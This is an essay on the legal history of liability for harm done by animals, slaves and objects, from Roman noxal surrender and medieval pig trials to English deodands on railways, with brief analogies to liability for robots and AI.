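An edict of the aediles, the magistrates in charge of Rome's streets and markets, banned people from keeping dogs, boars, wolves, bears, panthers or lions where the public regularly passed. Rodríguez Ennes (2018), in *El elenco de los animales*, prints a reconstruction of the Latin text, which forbids keeping such an animal in a way that would let it hurt anyone or do damage. According to Paulus, the ban also covered other dangerous animals, whether loose or tied up, if their keepers could not restrain them well enough to prevent harm.

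Anyone who broke this rule owed 200 solidi if the animal killed a free person, whatever the judge thought fair if it injured one, and double the amount of any other damage. Ulpian cannot have written the figure of 200 solidi, because emperors introduced the solidus, a gold coin, long after he died. Later editors must have converted or replaced an earlier amount. The historian David Daube argued that the edict originally specified no penalties.

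The edict addressed several weaknesses of the older action. It set a sum payable for a free person's death. The victim did not have to show that the animal had acted contrary to its nature, and the text gives the keeper no option to surrender the animal instead of paying. Liability depended on where and how he had chosen to keep the animal, so he could not have avoided it by arguing that a bear had stopped being his when it broke out. Jackson notes that, in later law at least, a victim could use both actions against the same defendant. But the edict applied only near places where people passed. Someone injured by an escaped bear in the hills would still have had to prove that its former owner had been careless.

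### Slaves

Surrender applied to people as well as animals. If a slave stole, damaged property or assaulted someone, the victim sued the master, who could pay the damages or hand over the slave. This is called *noxal liability*, from *noxa*, which means the harm or the one who did it. Plato's code has a similar rule for a slave who wounds a free man in anger, and it lets the wounded man treat the surrendered slave however he likes. Plato also foresaw a fraud that isn't possible with an animal, in which the slave and the supposed victim planned the wounding together so that the slave would change hands.

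A master who had ordered his slave's wrong, or had known about it and could have stopped it, lost the right to surrender the slave and was liable for the full amount as a wrongdoer himself. This rule concerned the master's knowledge of a particular act, whereas the Near Eastern laws on oxen concerned the owner's knowledge of the animal's habits. Knowledge of the particular act matters much more when an agent can follow orders, because a master can deliberately use him to do harm.

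Slaves also did business. *Serviles Personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) describes a tablet from first-century London that records the sale of a girl called Fortunata. Her buyer, Vegetus, was a slave owned by Montanus, who was himself a slave of the emperor. Many slaves managed a *peculium*, a fund of money and goods that the master let them use but legally owned. If a slave borrowed money without his master's approval, the lender could sue the master, but only for the value of the fund plus anything the master had gained from the loan. For example, if the slave borrowed ten gold coins, used five to pay a debt of his master's and wasted the rest, the master owed the lender five coins regardless of the fund's value, and the other five only as far as the fund could cover them. The judge deducted whatever the slave owed his master from the fund before working out how much was left for the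 lender.

Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, sees a useful parallel between Roman law on slaves and the law on robots. Roman law had to stop slaves' decisions from ruining their masters while protecting the people who dealt with the slaves, and he thinks the law on robots has to do both too. Some modern proposals for a fund attached to a robot are modelled on the peculium. But the parallel is closer for contracts than for injuries. A lender could ask about a slave's fund before lending, while a passer-by can't check beforehand whether there is money to compensate him if a slave or a car hits him. Roman victims of such wrongs relied on noxal liability.

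Slavery was an injustice, and using these rules as a model for machines does not make it less of one. Deibel (2021) says so in *Back to (for) the Future*, which compares AI with Roman slaves at length, and adds that masters tortured and sexually exploited the people they owned. *Book I. Of Persons*, the opening of the textbook that Justinian issued for law students, calls slavery contrary to the law of nature, under which everyone is born free. By Justinian's time, Romans had stopped surrendering their children because they considered it inhumane, but they still surrendered slaves. When Gaius asked what a fair limit on liability would be, he considered only what the master stood to lose, and not what would happen to a slave handed over to someone the slave had injured.

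Neither Deibel nor Pagallo recommends adopting the Roman rules. But Roman law on slaves shows that a legal system can manage losses caused by agents who plan, bargain and disobey without treating them as legal persons. Roman lawyers also used the same remedy, surrender, for slaves who could understand what they had done and for mules that could not. An AI system's intelligence may therefore matter less than expected in deciding who pays.

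Roman law on harmful animals cannot show that an AI system is in a slave's position. Slaves were people whom the law prevented from answering for themselves. If a master freed a slave who had injured someone, the victim could no longer sue the master and sued the freed man instead. Only his legal status had kept him from being a defendant before, whereas an ox could not have defended itself under any legal status.

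## Trials and executions of animals in medieval and early modern Europe

Roman jurists held that an animal could not commit a wrong because it lacked reason. But from the late Middle Ages, officials in France and nearby countries jailed pigs alongside people, condemned them for murder and paid hangmen to execute them. Church courts also summoned insects and mice to answer for eating crops. These were two procedures with different aims, though writers often call both "animal trials".

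Lords, towns and kings ran the secular courts, which tried single domestic animals, usually for killing a person, and normally sentenced them to death. Church courts dealt with swarms that were still causing damage, and tried to drive them off with a curse. Evans (1906), in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals*, takes this distinction from the legal historian Karl von Amira and gives a practical reason for it. Farmers turned to the Church for supernatural help because nobody could arrest all the weevils in a vineyard, as a sheriff could arrest a pig.

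### The sow of Savigny

On the Tuesday before Christmas 1456, a sow killed a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, at Savigny in Burgundy. Her captors found her at the scene with six bloodstained piglets. All seven became prisoners of Catherine de Barnault, the lady who held the local court. The record of what followed is unusually full, and *Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins, 2023) examines it in detail.

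The court met on 10 January 1457 before a judge, Nicolas Quarroillon. The lady's prosecutor brought the case. The clerk named nine witnesses but only one defendant, the pigs' owner, Jehan Bailly, and attributed the boy's death to Bailly's "fault and blame". Yet nobody had jailed Bailly. The judge asked him three times whether he could give any reason not to punish the sow, and he replied that he did not want to say anything.

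After consulting legal experts and the custom of Burgundy, Quarroillon sentenced the sow to be hanged by her hind feet from a tree. The executioner, Étienne Poinceau, came from Chalon-sur-Saône, about 60 kilometres away. He took her to the tree on a cart, as he might have taken a human convict, and hanged her.

The piglets were a harder case, because nobody could show that they had eaten any of the boy. The judge postponed his decision and offered to return them to Bailly if Bailly gave security that he would bring them back if such proof turned up. Bailly refused and disowned them. Nearly a month later, the court declared them ownerless property and awarded them to the lady. Humphrey (2011), in *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, writes that the court acquitted them because they were so young, but the passages Gins quotes mention only the lack of proof.

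The clerk described the sow's act as both "murder" and "homicide". In French law at the time, murder usually meant a planned or treacherous killing, and homicide one committed in the heat of the moment. But nothing suggests that anyone at Savigny investigated why the sow had attacked. The rabbis of the Mishnah would have asked what an ox intended before condemning it, but at Savigny it was enough that people had caught the sow in the act and that her owner offered no defence. The word "murder" therefore probably reflects how serious the court thought the death was more than what it thought the sow had intended. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, finds the same vocabulary in receipts for other executions. She argues that the legal terms, the prison and the professional hangman helped officials fit the death into a category they already knew how to handle.

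### Weevils with a lawyer

*Animal Trials* (Dinzelbacher, 2002) reconstructs the Church's procedure from the documents of the bishop's court at Lausanne. After a community complained, the court appointed a proxy, who had a messenger order the vermin to appear on a set date. At the hearing, the judge took one of them in his hand and commanded it to leave the area by a deadline. If the vermin stayed, as they usually did, he cursed and excommunicated them, and the local people held a procession. Excommunication made little sense as a penalty, since the vermin had never belonged to the Church.

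Some cases involved much more argument. In 1587, the people of Saint-Julien, near Saint-Jean-de-Maurienne in the Alps, took legal action against weevils that were destroying their vines. *Vermin Trials* (Leeson, 2013) describes how the court appointed two legal representatives to defend the weevils. Lawyers in such cases commonly argued that God had made the insects too, and that the insects had as much right as the farmers to eat what the earth produced.

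The villagers eventually tired of the case and offered to settle. Their lawyer drew up a contract giving the weevils a nearby piece of land, La Grand Feisse. The weevils' lawyer rejected it because the land did not have enough for them to live on, and the court sent experts to inspect it. The case lasted more than eight months. Nobody knows how it ended, because vermin destroyed the last page of the record. Humphrey says the weevils received a vineyard, but the surviving record does not show this.

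Around 1520, a judge at Glurns, in South Tyrol, banished the local field mice but gave the pregnant and very young ones extra time to leave. Dinzelbacher points out that the documents are still in the local archives, which suggests that the case was real.

### How good the evidence is

Evans's book lists around two hundred cases and is still the source most writers use. He took much of his material from two French scholars, Jacques Berriat-Saint-Prix and Léon Ménabréa, who published in 1829 and 1846. MacGregor calls Evans "at times a dubious source". Sara McDougall, a historian at John Jay College in New York, says in Atlas Obscura's *The Truth and Myth Behind Animal Trials in the Middle Ages* that the nineteenth-century scholars rarely explained where they had found their cases. She says some of the medieval cases were inventions or textbook exercises meant to keep students awake, but accepts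 that other trials did happen.

McDougall also doubts the most famous case, in which the French jurist Bartholomé Chassenée supposedly made his name by defending the rats of Autun, which had eaten the local barley. When the rats failed to appear, he argued that the summons had not reached all of them, then that the old and feeble ones needed longer to travel, and finally that cats made the journey unsafe. McDougall says that someone made the case up to defame him. Dinzelbacher more cautiously suggests that later writers may have confused Chassenée's own cases with ones he only discussed. Chassenée did publish a long legal treatise on proceedings against vermin in 1531, so at least one leading lawyer took the subject seriously, even if the Autun trial never happened.

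The early sources do not support the supposed first trial of a pig either. Evans reported that the monks of Sainte-Geneviève had a convicted pig burned at Fontenay, near Paris, in 1266, and many scholars have repeated this. Frank, in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, found no charge, hearing or sentence in the two early versions of the story. The pig was burned *en la cour*, which Frank reads as "in the courtyard". He thinks the villagers most likely burned it because they considered it impure after it had eaten human flesh. In another popular story, the hangman of Falaise dressed a sow in human clothes in 1386. Humphrey repeats it, but Gins notes that the original source, a short receipt, mentions no clothes.

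The best evidence comes from financial accounts, because officials had to justify their spending. MacGregor found many relevant entries in Burgundy's archives and compared them with published ones from Normandy and the area around Paris. In 1349, the prison at Pont-de-l'Arche in Normandy charged two deniers a day to feed a pig for 146 days, the same rate it charged for a man suspected of stealing cloth. In 1403, officials at Mantes brought in a hangman from Paris, over fifty kilometres away, and paid him fifty-four sous to hang a pig. They also paid for a cart, ropes and a new pair of gloves. The town of Rouvre had a gallows built in 1404 to hang three pigs.

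These entries leave little doubt that the executions took place. They are weaker evidence of trials, because a receipt for a hanging seldom shows whether a judge heard evidence first. Few cases are as well documented as Savigny's, and even that record is known only from the transcript that Berriat-Saint-Prix published. The original is probably still in the French national library, but nobody has found it.

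*Medieval Animal Trials* (2013) reports at least 85 medieval cases. Gins counts over two hundred in premodern Europe, more than a quarter of them against pigs. Most cases come from France, and many from Switzerland. Dinzelbacher finds none in England before the eighteenth century, although the English Crown could claim an animal that killed someone, or its value. The practice peaked in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so "medieval" is a misleading label for much of it.

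### Why try a pig?

The psychologist Humphrey thinks the trials helped people who feared that the world might not be lawful. The courts' job, in his words, was "to impose order on a world of accidents", which they did by treating accidents as crimes. The legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman similarly suggests that a trial gave the community a story that fitted an uncontrollable event into its ideas of justice.

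In 1317 a horse killed a man in Bondy, near Paris, and its owner hid it before the authorities could seize it. The judges made the owner pay a fine and the value of the horse. They then had a model of the horse dragged to the gallows and hanged. Hanging a model made nobody safer and raised no money, so the ceremony itself must have mattered to the judges.

A pig killing a child was not mysterious, which is a difficulty for this theory. According to Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution*, there are hundreds of records of such deaths across medieval Europe. Pigs ate almost anything, often wandered freely and could easily overpower a small child. The court at Savigny attributed the death to Bailly's failure to look after his animals. Gins also objects that the theory assumes medieval people lived in permanent anxiety and found courtrooms comforting.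 Nor can the theory explain where the trials took place, because pigs presumably killed children in England too. The ritual more plausibly expressed outrage at a death everyone understood, which fits the fact that most of the victims in the secular cases were children.

Many learned writers opposed the trials. In 1283 the French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote that animals could not commit crimes because they did not know good from evil, and that punishing them was pointless because they could not understand why they were suffering. He blamed the custom on lords who wanted the profits. Thomas Aquinas considered it useless and blasphemous to curse creatures that lack reason, though he allowed prayers against a devil that might be leading them astray. Courts could have cited the Exodus rule that a goring ox be stoned, but Dinzelbacher thinks it had little influence, since they hanged, burned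 or buried animals instead. That argument is not decisive, because a court could adopt the principle of killing the animal without adopting the method.

The trial procedure probably came from learned law. Esther Cohen's *Law, Folklore and Animal Lore* (1986) places the trials between popular and elite legal culture, and stresses that qualified magistrates passed the sentences in properly constituted courts. Gins cites Cohen's later view that vermin trials continued mainly because ordinary people hired lawyers to press for them. Dinzelbacher adds that officials in this period gained the power to prosecute without a private complaint, but could not lawfully execute anyone without a trial. They applied the same rule to pigs. These changes would explain why the cases begin only in the later Middle Ages, though people may well have held the same beliefs about animals earlier.

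Dinzelbacher's full explanation has six parts: social insecurity, Roman legal procedure, the authority of priests over all creatures, the comfort of ritual, the fees that lords and lawyers earned, and a tendency to treat animals as persons in extreme situations. All six may have played some part, but a list this broad can fit almost any case, which makes the explanation hard to disprove.

Lords also had a political reason to hold executions, which displayed their right to do so. The dukes of Burgundy restricted the power to impose the most spectacular punishments. The lady of Savigny apparently lacked this power, and Gins suggests that she used the presence of two of the duke's officials to make her court's sentence look legitimate.

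Another explanation is that courts wanted to frighten careless owners. In 1567 a court at Senlis condemned a sow for killing a baby girl and, in the same ruling, banned residents from letting such animals run loose, under threat of a fine. Dinzelbacher cites other court records that describe executions as warnings to owners. Some courts apparently hoped to warn animals too. In 1595 the authorities in Leiden executed a dog that had bitten a child, to deter all other dogs. Deterrence explains why owners lost their animals and why the hangings were public, but not why courts paid for months in prison or a hangman's journey when they could have fined the owner and had a local butcher kill the pig in the village square.

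### Did vermin trials help the Church collect its tithes?

The economist Leeson proposes an explanation for only the vermin trials. Farmers owed the Church a tithe, typically about a tenth of their produce, but could easily hide part of the harvest. The Church threatened cheats with the same curses it used on insects. If a court cursed a swarm and the swarm then left, farmers had some reason to think the curses worked, and therefore to pay the full tithe.

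The court had to choose how long a trial should last. Insects always leave or die eventually, so their departure after a very long trial proves nothing. Their departure after a short trial is more impressive but less likely. Leeson calculates the best compromise. Suppose the tithe is 10%, so a farmer saves ten coins by hiding a hundred coins' worth of grain. Suppose also that he considers the damage to his soul, if the curses are real, as bad as losing twenty coins. He will pay honestly only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the curses are real. He currently thinks the chance is 25%.

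In Leeson's model, insects always leave if the curses are real, so the court should make the trial just long enough to give them a one-in-three chance of leaving naturally if the curses aren't real. The farmer sees a 25% chance that they will leave because of the curse and another 25% chance (a third of the remaining 75%) that they will leave anyway. If they leave, he concludes that the curses are as likely to be real as not, which is just enough to make him pay. The trial thus gives the Church an even chance of full payment from a man who would otherwise have cheated, even if he knows what the court is doing.

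Some courts connected vermin trials with tithes. At Troyes in 1516, a court that cursed insects also told the plaintiffs to pay their tithes without fraud. Leeson mapped 46 vermin trials held between 1450 and 1700. They cluster in eastern France, northern Italy and western Switzerland, in areas with either many witch trials or many Waldensians, members of a dissident Christian movement that denied the power of excommunication. He also found that, over a longer period, regions with more witch trials in a given century had more vermin trials. He describes the evidence as "far from definitive".

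Leeson's theory is weaker than the statistics suggest. The 46 trials come from Evans's flawed register. Witch trials are also a poor measure of doubt about the Church's powers, because a region with busy courts and well-preserved archives would show more trials of every kind. The theory predicts long trials, and many were long, but so are most disputes in which lawyers on both sides insist on correct procedure. Chassenée's defence of the rats, one of Leeson's main examples of a court tolerating delay, may never have happened. Dinzelbacher also notes that farmers themselves requested the vermin trials, although a bishop could still have found the trials useful.

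Historians could test Leeson's theory directly against tithe accounts. If it is right, payments should have risen when insects left after a trial, but not when they left without one. To test explanations of the secular trials, historians would need a list of every death caused by pigs in one district, including those that never reached a court. If the aim was to deter owners, courts should have acted mostly where the owner had been careless, and should often have fined him as well. If the aim was to answer public outrage, they should have tried animals after the most shocking deaths, even when the owner had done nothing wrong. If trials clustered where two lords disputed the right to hang people, that would suggest a political motive. No one seems to have assembled such a list, and the surviving cases are too scattered to replace it.

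### What happened to the owners

Most owners lost the animal, which the authorities usually executed or kept. Bailly lost all seven of his pigs, and Gins describes no fine, no payment to him for the sow and no payment from him to the boy's parents. Unlike a Roman victim, the family did not receive the animal either.

Under a collection of Burgundian customs from about 1270 to 1360, if an ox or a horse killed someone, the lord confiscated it and sold it for his own profit. Other animals that killed were to be hanged by the hind feet, and Jews who killed were to be hanged the same way. Gins interprets this as a way of degrading Jews by classing them with beasts. Courts did not always follow the distinction between species, since Dijon executed a horse in 1389. Where they did, Beaumanoir's suspicion about greedy lords seems fair for oxen and horses, but less so for pigs, because hanging a pig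 cost the lord money.

A powerful owner could sometimes get his animals back. In 1379, after three sows killed a swineherd's son at Saint-Marcel-lès-Jussey, officials seized two whole herds as accomplices. The local prior petitioned Duke Philip the Bold of Burgundy, who pardoned all but the main offenders. According to Atlas Obscura, owners had to pay for an animal's keep in prison, but MacGregor's receipts list these costs among officials' expenses.

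A court that tried an animal could also punish its owner. In 1499, a court near Chartres condemned a pig to hang for killing an infant and fined its owners eighteen francs for negligence. Evans explains that the infant was their foster child, so they had failed in their care of the victim as well as of the pig. At Bondy, the man who hid his horse owed its value plus a fine, which was more than he would have lost by giving it up.

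Even so, a trial could work out well for an owner. The court at Savigny blamed Bailly in writing but took only his pigs. Gins thinks Bailly kept silent to avoid punishment. By disowning the piglets, he also avoided answering for them later. He lost only the value of his animals, as he would have under the Roman rule of surrender, but the benefit went to the lady of Savigny instead of the victim's family. Burgundian custom encouraged people to settle disputes privately, so he may have paid the parents something the court never recorded. If his pigs had only damaged a neighbour's goods, the neighbour could have sued him for compensation.

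## Deodands: forfeiting the thing that killed, until the railways

When an animal or an object killed someone in England, a coroner's jury could name it a *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and its owner forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown. In the Middle Ages, English courts used this forfeiture instead of hanging pigs for homicide. The practice was already old when officials first wrote it down in the 1270s, and Parliament abolished it only in 1846. In its last years juries applied it to steamboats and trains, which makes it the best-documented case of applying an old rule about harmful things to a new machine that killed many people.

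### How a jury named a deodand

A coroner, the local official who looked into sudden deaths, called a jury to an inquest to decide how the person had died. If the jurors thought an animal or a movable object had caused the death, they could declare it a deodand and put a value on it. Their task was to explain the death, and nobody charged the horse or the cart with anything. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, a study of the inquest and its history, treats this as a crucial difference from the trials on the Continent.

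In theory, the owner's loss depended on whether the thing had been moving. Lord Campbell, a former Attorney General who led the campaign to abolish deodands, explained the rule to the House of Lords in February 1845 (his speech is in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). If a man climbed up the wheel of a stationary wagon, fell off and died, the owner lost only the wheel, but if the wagon was moving, the owner lost the wagon, the horses and the load. Owners who had done nothing wrong still lost their property, because the forfeiture was not a punishment.

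Lawyers had added some odd exceptions. Anything fixed to land or a building was exempt, such as a door that fell on a visitor. An owner lost his ship and its cargo if a man fell from it into fresh water, but not if the man fell into salt water. The Lord Chancellor followed Campbell's examples with his own, in which a cart overturned and threw a man under the wheel of a passing hay wagon. Both vehicles were forfeit, along with their horses and the hay.

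According to Campbell, the money originally paid for masses for the dead person's soul. In many places the Crown later granted its right to deodands to the lord of the manor or to a town, and some of the money went to repairing bridges or supporting people with leprosy. Historians disagree about whether an owner could always keep the thing by paying the jury's valuation, but owners often seem to have done so. The bereaved family had no right to the thing or the money.

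Some families received money anyway. In London in 1825, the widow of a hairdresser received a £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run him over. In 1837 Robert Cocking, a stuntman, died when his parachute failed at Vauxhall Gardens, and the Treasury agreed to give the parachute to a fund for his widow, but she never collected it. Kirton-Darling reports that in 1833 jurors apparently got a shipowner to support John Skinner's widow by threatening him with a deodand.

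### Centuries of small sums

Medieval jurors did not follow the lawyers' rules closely, and they usually chose something cheap to forfeit. William Bonefaunt of London, drunk and naked, went to the top of a staircase to relieve himself and fell down it. The jury valued the stair at sixpence. In 1336 a drunken sailor, Elyas Ide, fell from a mast. The jurors found that only a rope had been moving on the ship, so the owner lost the rope, worth ten shillings, and kept his ship. At Bedford in 1272, William le Cupere climbed into a church belfry after two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury named the ladder he had used to get in, also worth sixpence, although he had not fallen from it.

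A lawyer writing in 1845 under the initials H.B. claimed that juries had always set deodands "with great moderation", out of respect for property and for owners who had done nothing wrong. The historian H. Smith suggests that juries disliked the stigma a large award would put on respectable people. Another historian, T. Sutton, however, has found valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, although most writers thought the practice had nearly died out by then. But the totals stayed small even at the end. In the final Commons debate, on 11 August 1846, one member put the Crown's income from deodands at £700 or £800 a year (Hansard, *House Of Commons*), although one jury had by then tried to take £2,000 from a single railway company.

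### Steamboats and trains

The first recorded railway deodand followed the older pattern. In April 1833, three wagons of sand ran over a girl, Jane Hazell, and the jury set a deodand of £2 on one wagon and its sand. In October 1835, the wash of the steamship City of Aberdeen capsized a boat on the Thames, and a man died. The Spectator, a weekly newspaper, reported a deodand of £60 on the ship.

Three years later, the sums were much larger. A boiler on the Hull steamboat Victoria burst in March 1838 and killed five people. In June, The Spectator reported that a boiler had burst on the same vessel again, killing nine. According to The Spectator, the jury called the death it was considering accidental but found that the boilers were unsafe and their plates too thin, and it levied £1,500 on the boiler and engine. The first explosion had given the owners about as clear a warning as the owner of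 an ox could get in Exodus, though the law of deodands did not require a warning.

In late 1840, two trains collided near Harrow on the London and Birmingham Railway, killing a driver named Simpson and a man named Dawson. The Spectator reported evidence from Simpson's stoker that Simpson had once driven straight over a red signal board at Harrow that he could have seen from two miles away. On the night of the crash, the stoker said, Simpson did not fully shut off the steam despite a red light ahead. The jury found Simpson guilty of murdering Dawson and put a deodand of £2,000 on the two engines and their tenders. It also faulted the directors for keeping a reckless driver in their service and giving printed instructions to men who could not read. An agent for the lord of the manor claimed the money at the inquest.

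Before dawn on 24 December 1841, a Great Western goods train ran into a fall of earth in the cutting at Sonning, near Reading. The Spectator described the passengers as mostly stonemasons and their wives. Their carriages were between the engine and a long line of heavily loaded wagons, which crushed them. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth died in hospital. The first inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It attached "great blame" to the company for placing passengers next to the engine, and also blamed the company for not keeping a proper watch on the cutting. A second jury added £100 for the ninth death, which is why some histories give a total of £1,100.

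Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, testified that passengers were safest near the front of a goods train, because other trains sometimes ran into the back. That may have been true, but the jurors were certainly right about what had happened in the cutting. Brunel and the jurors disagreed about a design that traded one danger for another, and the deodand let the jurors express their view as a sum of money.

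Smith argues that juries in such cases had little choice, because the old rule about motion covered the whole train and a train was obviously expensive. Prices reported in The Spectator in 1851 support him: an engine cost £1,200 or more and a carriage about £300. At those prices, the two engines at Harrow were worth at least £2,400, and the engine and three passenger carriages at Sonning at least £2,100, so both juries asked for less than the machinery was worth. Much of the increase in the size of deodands since the Middle Ages came from applying an old rule to a far more expensive object.

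Kirton-Darling objects that juries could still have named a single wagon, as Jane Hazell's jury did, and the reasons juries gave suggest that they did not want to. After the guide of Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage died of injuries from a crash into a silversmith's shop, a London jury imposed a £10 deodand on the carriage. The Spectator quotes the jury's purpose, "to show that the Jury disapproved" of such machines on ordinary roads. Campbell complained that juries had reversed the law by finding no deodand where the owner was blameless, although the law provided for one, and imposing one for gross neglect, which the law left to the criminal courts.

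### How the companies answered

Railway companies nearly always sent a lawyer and at least one director to inquests, and they resisted payment if they lost. After a fatal accident on the Eastern Counties Railway in 1840, The Spectator reported that a juror said he had heard the company meant "not to pay a shilling". The local lord of the manor was said to be planning to divide the money among three widows.

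The Court of Queen's Bench, a senior court in London, quashed most large awards. According to Hansard, Campbell said in 1845 that for ten years the court had almost invariably quashed awards meant to punish negligence. Part of the court's reasoning made a large award hard to justify whatever the jury found. A jury that recorded gross negligence had described manslaughter and should have returned that verdict against the person responsible, while a jury that recorded no negligence had no reason to ask for a large sum.

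Both Sonning awards failed. The Times had reported that the friends of each dead passenger would get £100, and Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor, had to write to the paper to discourage them. Great Western's accounts show hospital bills for the injured but apparently no payment to Palmer. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, struck down another award of £800 in 1842. The Spectator recalled in 1851 that the courts had also disallowed the deodands for steamboat boiler explosions. Companies did not always win, though, and Kirton-Darling cites an unsuccessful challenge in an 1839 case against the Grand Junction railway.

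The coroner at Harrow was Thomas Wakley, a doctor, radical member of Parliament and founder of The Lancet. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in July 1846 about a £2,000 deodand on the London and Birmingham Railway, which must be the Harrow one. Expecting a challenge, he had sent the jury's finding to the Attorney General and then to a leading barrister, who said that "it would hold water". Wakley said that Queen's Bench treated it as almost worse than waste paper, but he didn't give the legal reason. It may have been the murder verdict against Simpson, since Campbell maintained that deodands did not apply to murder, though if so, several eminent lawyers had missed the point.

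It is hard to tell whether the threat of a deodand made travel safer. The Victorian Web (2018) reproduces an official return that counts 22 deaths in public railway accidents in the last five months of 1840 and 24 in the whole of 1841, so the monthly rate fell by more than half. The timing fits the large awards of 1840, but the officials gave much of the credit for the fall in collisions to fixed signals, better lamps and proper timetables, which a government inspector had recommended. Companies may have followed his advice partly because they feared juries, but we can't tell that from the return.

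### The bargain of 1846

Campbell's second complaint about the law was more serious. A passenger who broke a leg through a railway's negligence could sue, but if he died, his family could not. A court had applied this rule in *Baker v Bolton* in 1808 to a man whose wife died after a stagecoach accident. The usual justification was that a human life was too valuable to price. Hansard records Lord Brougham, another former Lord Chancellor, saying that this argument made life either infinitely valuable or worth nothing. It also records Campbell telling the Lord Chancellor that a railway would be extremely sorry to break one of the Lord Chancellor's limbs but would "not care one farthing" if it killed him.

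In February 1842, two months after Sonning, a member asked whether the government would change the law, and the Attorney General replied that he knew of no such intention, according to Hansard. When Campbell raised the subject in 1845, he insisted on linking the two reforms. According to Hansard, he said he would hardly dare to abolish deodands, "however absurd", until Parliament had replaced them with some other check on negligence. Denman, whose own court had quashed so many deodands, called them the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct.

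The railway companies had already defeated the deodand in court, and the bill that threatened them was the one that let families sue. Campbell expected them to use their influence in Parliament against him, and had heard that a single company could muster eighty votes. Some historians nevertheless credit the abolition of deodands to that influence.

In the last debate, the member James Stuart-Wortley defended deodands as "cheap and ready" compensation for the poor, and wanted a committee to study the question. The Attorney General objected that the amount of a deodand depended on the value of the instrument and not on the harm. The House voted against the committee by 51 to 6. The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August 1846, and the Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, followed eight days later.

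### What families gained and what the public lost

Suppose an engine worth £1,200 kills a clerk who supports his family on £100 a year, and a pony worth £5 kills another clerk on the same salary. Before 1846, the deodand could be as much as £1,200 for the engine and £5 for the pony, and neither family was entitled to any of the money. Under the new Act, each family could claim, and a jury would start from the same lost income in both cases. Awards now depended on the victim's earnings, which was unfair in a different way. Before the bill passed, the Attorney General pointed out that one railway accident might kill an artisan and a man with £10,000 a year, and that the company would owe their families very different amounts for the same act.

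Each family also had to prove fault. According to Hansard, the Lord Advocate, Scotland's senior law officer, told the Commons that the bill created no new ground of liability. Relatives could recover only if the victim could have sued had he lived, and for a railway accident that normally meant showing negligence. Wakley had thought it unjust that a company could prove it examined every wheel before departure and still face a deodand when one came off and killed somebody. Under the Act, the company in his example would owe nothing, and the family would bear the whole loss. In the same year, in *May v Burdett*, Queen's Bench held that the keeper of a monkey known to bite was liable without proof of carelessness.

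The Act's wording and the judges' rulings also limited claims. A Victorian magazine article republished on Dickens Journals Online complained that a niece who depended entirely on her uncle could claim nothing for his death, however reckless the railway. Courts compensated only financial loss, so the death of someone with no dependants might cost a company nothing. Judges also held that workers had accepted the dangers of their jobs when they signed their contracts. Claims increased, especially for railway passengers, but many families could not afford to bring one. A mines inspector wrote in 1853 that after a husband's death, however gross the neglect, "all interests are arrayed against the survivors".

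The public lost a way of responding to a death that did not depend on the family being able to sue. An inquest met within days, often in a pub near the scene, and working-class people could sit on its jury. Kirton-Darling considers the change a serious loss, because it moved judgment away from the community and gave bereaved families a right to sue that most could not use. This argument is persuasive about the families but less so about the juries, because Queen's Bench had already struck down most of the sums they imposed. By 1846 the deodand was chiefly a threat, useful in bargaining with owners who would rather settle than fight, as large companies would not.

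Juries could still criticise railway companies after 1846. In 1851, after a collision in Sutton Tunnel on a Chester race day, a jury found the railway's management "defective and inefficient" and recommended lights, longer gaps between trains and staff at the tunnel entrances. The Spectator saw no sufficient way to make the company comply, and doubted that a fine would have worked either, because every crash already destroyed engines and carriages worth hundreds or thousands of pounds, yet companies went on saving money on wages. Each shareholder felt only a fraction of any loss. It suggested that transporting a director or two to a penal colony would soon produce safe railways.

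### Ships, cars and cash as defendants

Courts can still proceed against a thing in some cases. If a ship damages another vessel in a collision, or its crew go unpaid, the other vessel's owner or the crew can bring an action *in rem* (against the thing). A court officer arrests the ship, and if nobody pays or gives security, the court can sell it. Some of these claims stay with the ship when it changes hands, much as a Roman claim followed a mule to its new owner.

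American governments use a similar procedure, civil forfeiture, to take property connected with crime. Some cases are named after the property, such as *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania*. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a leased yacht on which police had found marijuana, although the leasing company knew nothing about it. The court discussed deodands at length but accepted that they had never become part of American common law. Civil forfeiture grew out of customs and shipping statutes, so it is related to the deodand but not directly descended from it. It requires an offence but not a death. Since 2000, innocent owners in most federal cases have had a defence that owners of deodands never had.

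The best-known explanation for these survivals comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that people first pursued objects "to gratify the passion of revenge", a phrase quoted in Wilson's *Governing "Things"* (2024), which follows attempts to punish nonhuman things from Xerxes, who had the Hellespont whipped, to modern orders to withdraw AI models. Holmes thought later generations forgot this motive but kept the rule and invented sensible reasons for it. He gave the example of a leased ship that causes a collision. Its owner has no control over the crew and owes nothing personally, yet a court can sell his ship to pay for the damage. Lawyers justified this by saying that a foreign owner might be out of reach while his ship was in port. Holmes accepted that this reason had helped to keep the practice alive, but he believed the practice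 began with people treating the ship as if it were a person.

The practical reason may be enough by itself. In *The Dictator* (1892), an English judge treated the arrest of a ship as a way to make its owner come to court. Once the owner appeared, he could owe more than the security he had given to release the ship, which makes little sense if the ship is the wrongdoer. The historian Geoffrey MacCormack also doubts that juries who named deodands thought the objects were evil. At the Harrow railway inquest, the jurors named two engines as deodands and then blamed the directors. The railway inquests fit Holmes's account of how an old form acquires new purposes, but they are poor evidence that anyone wanted revenge on a machine.

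## The common law of dangerous animals: known vice, wild species and strict liability

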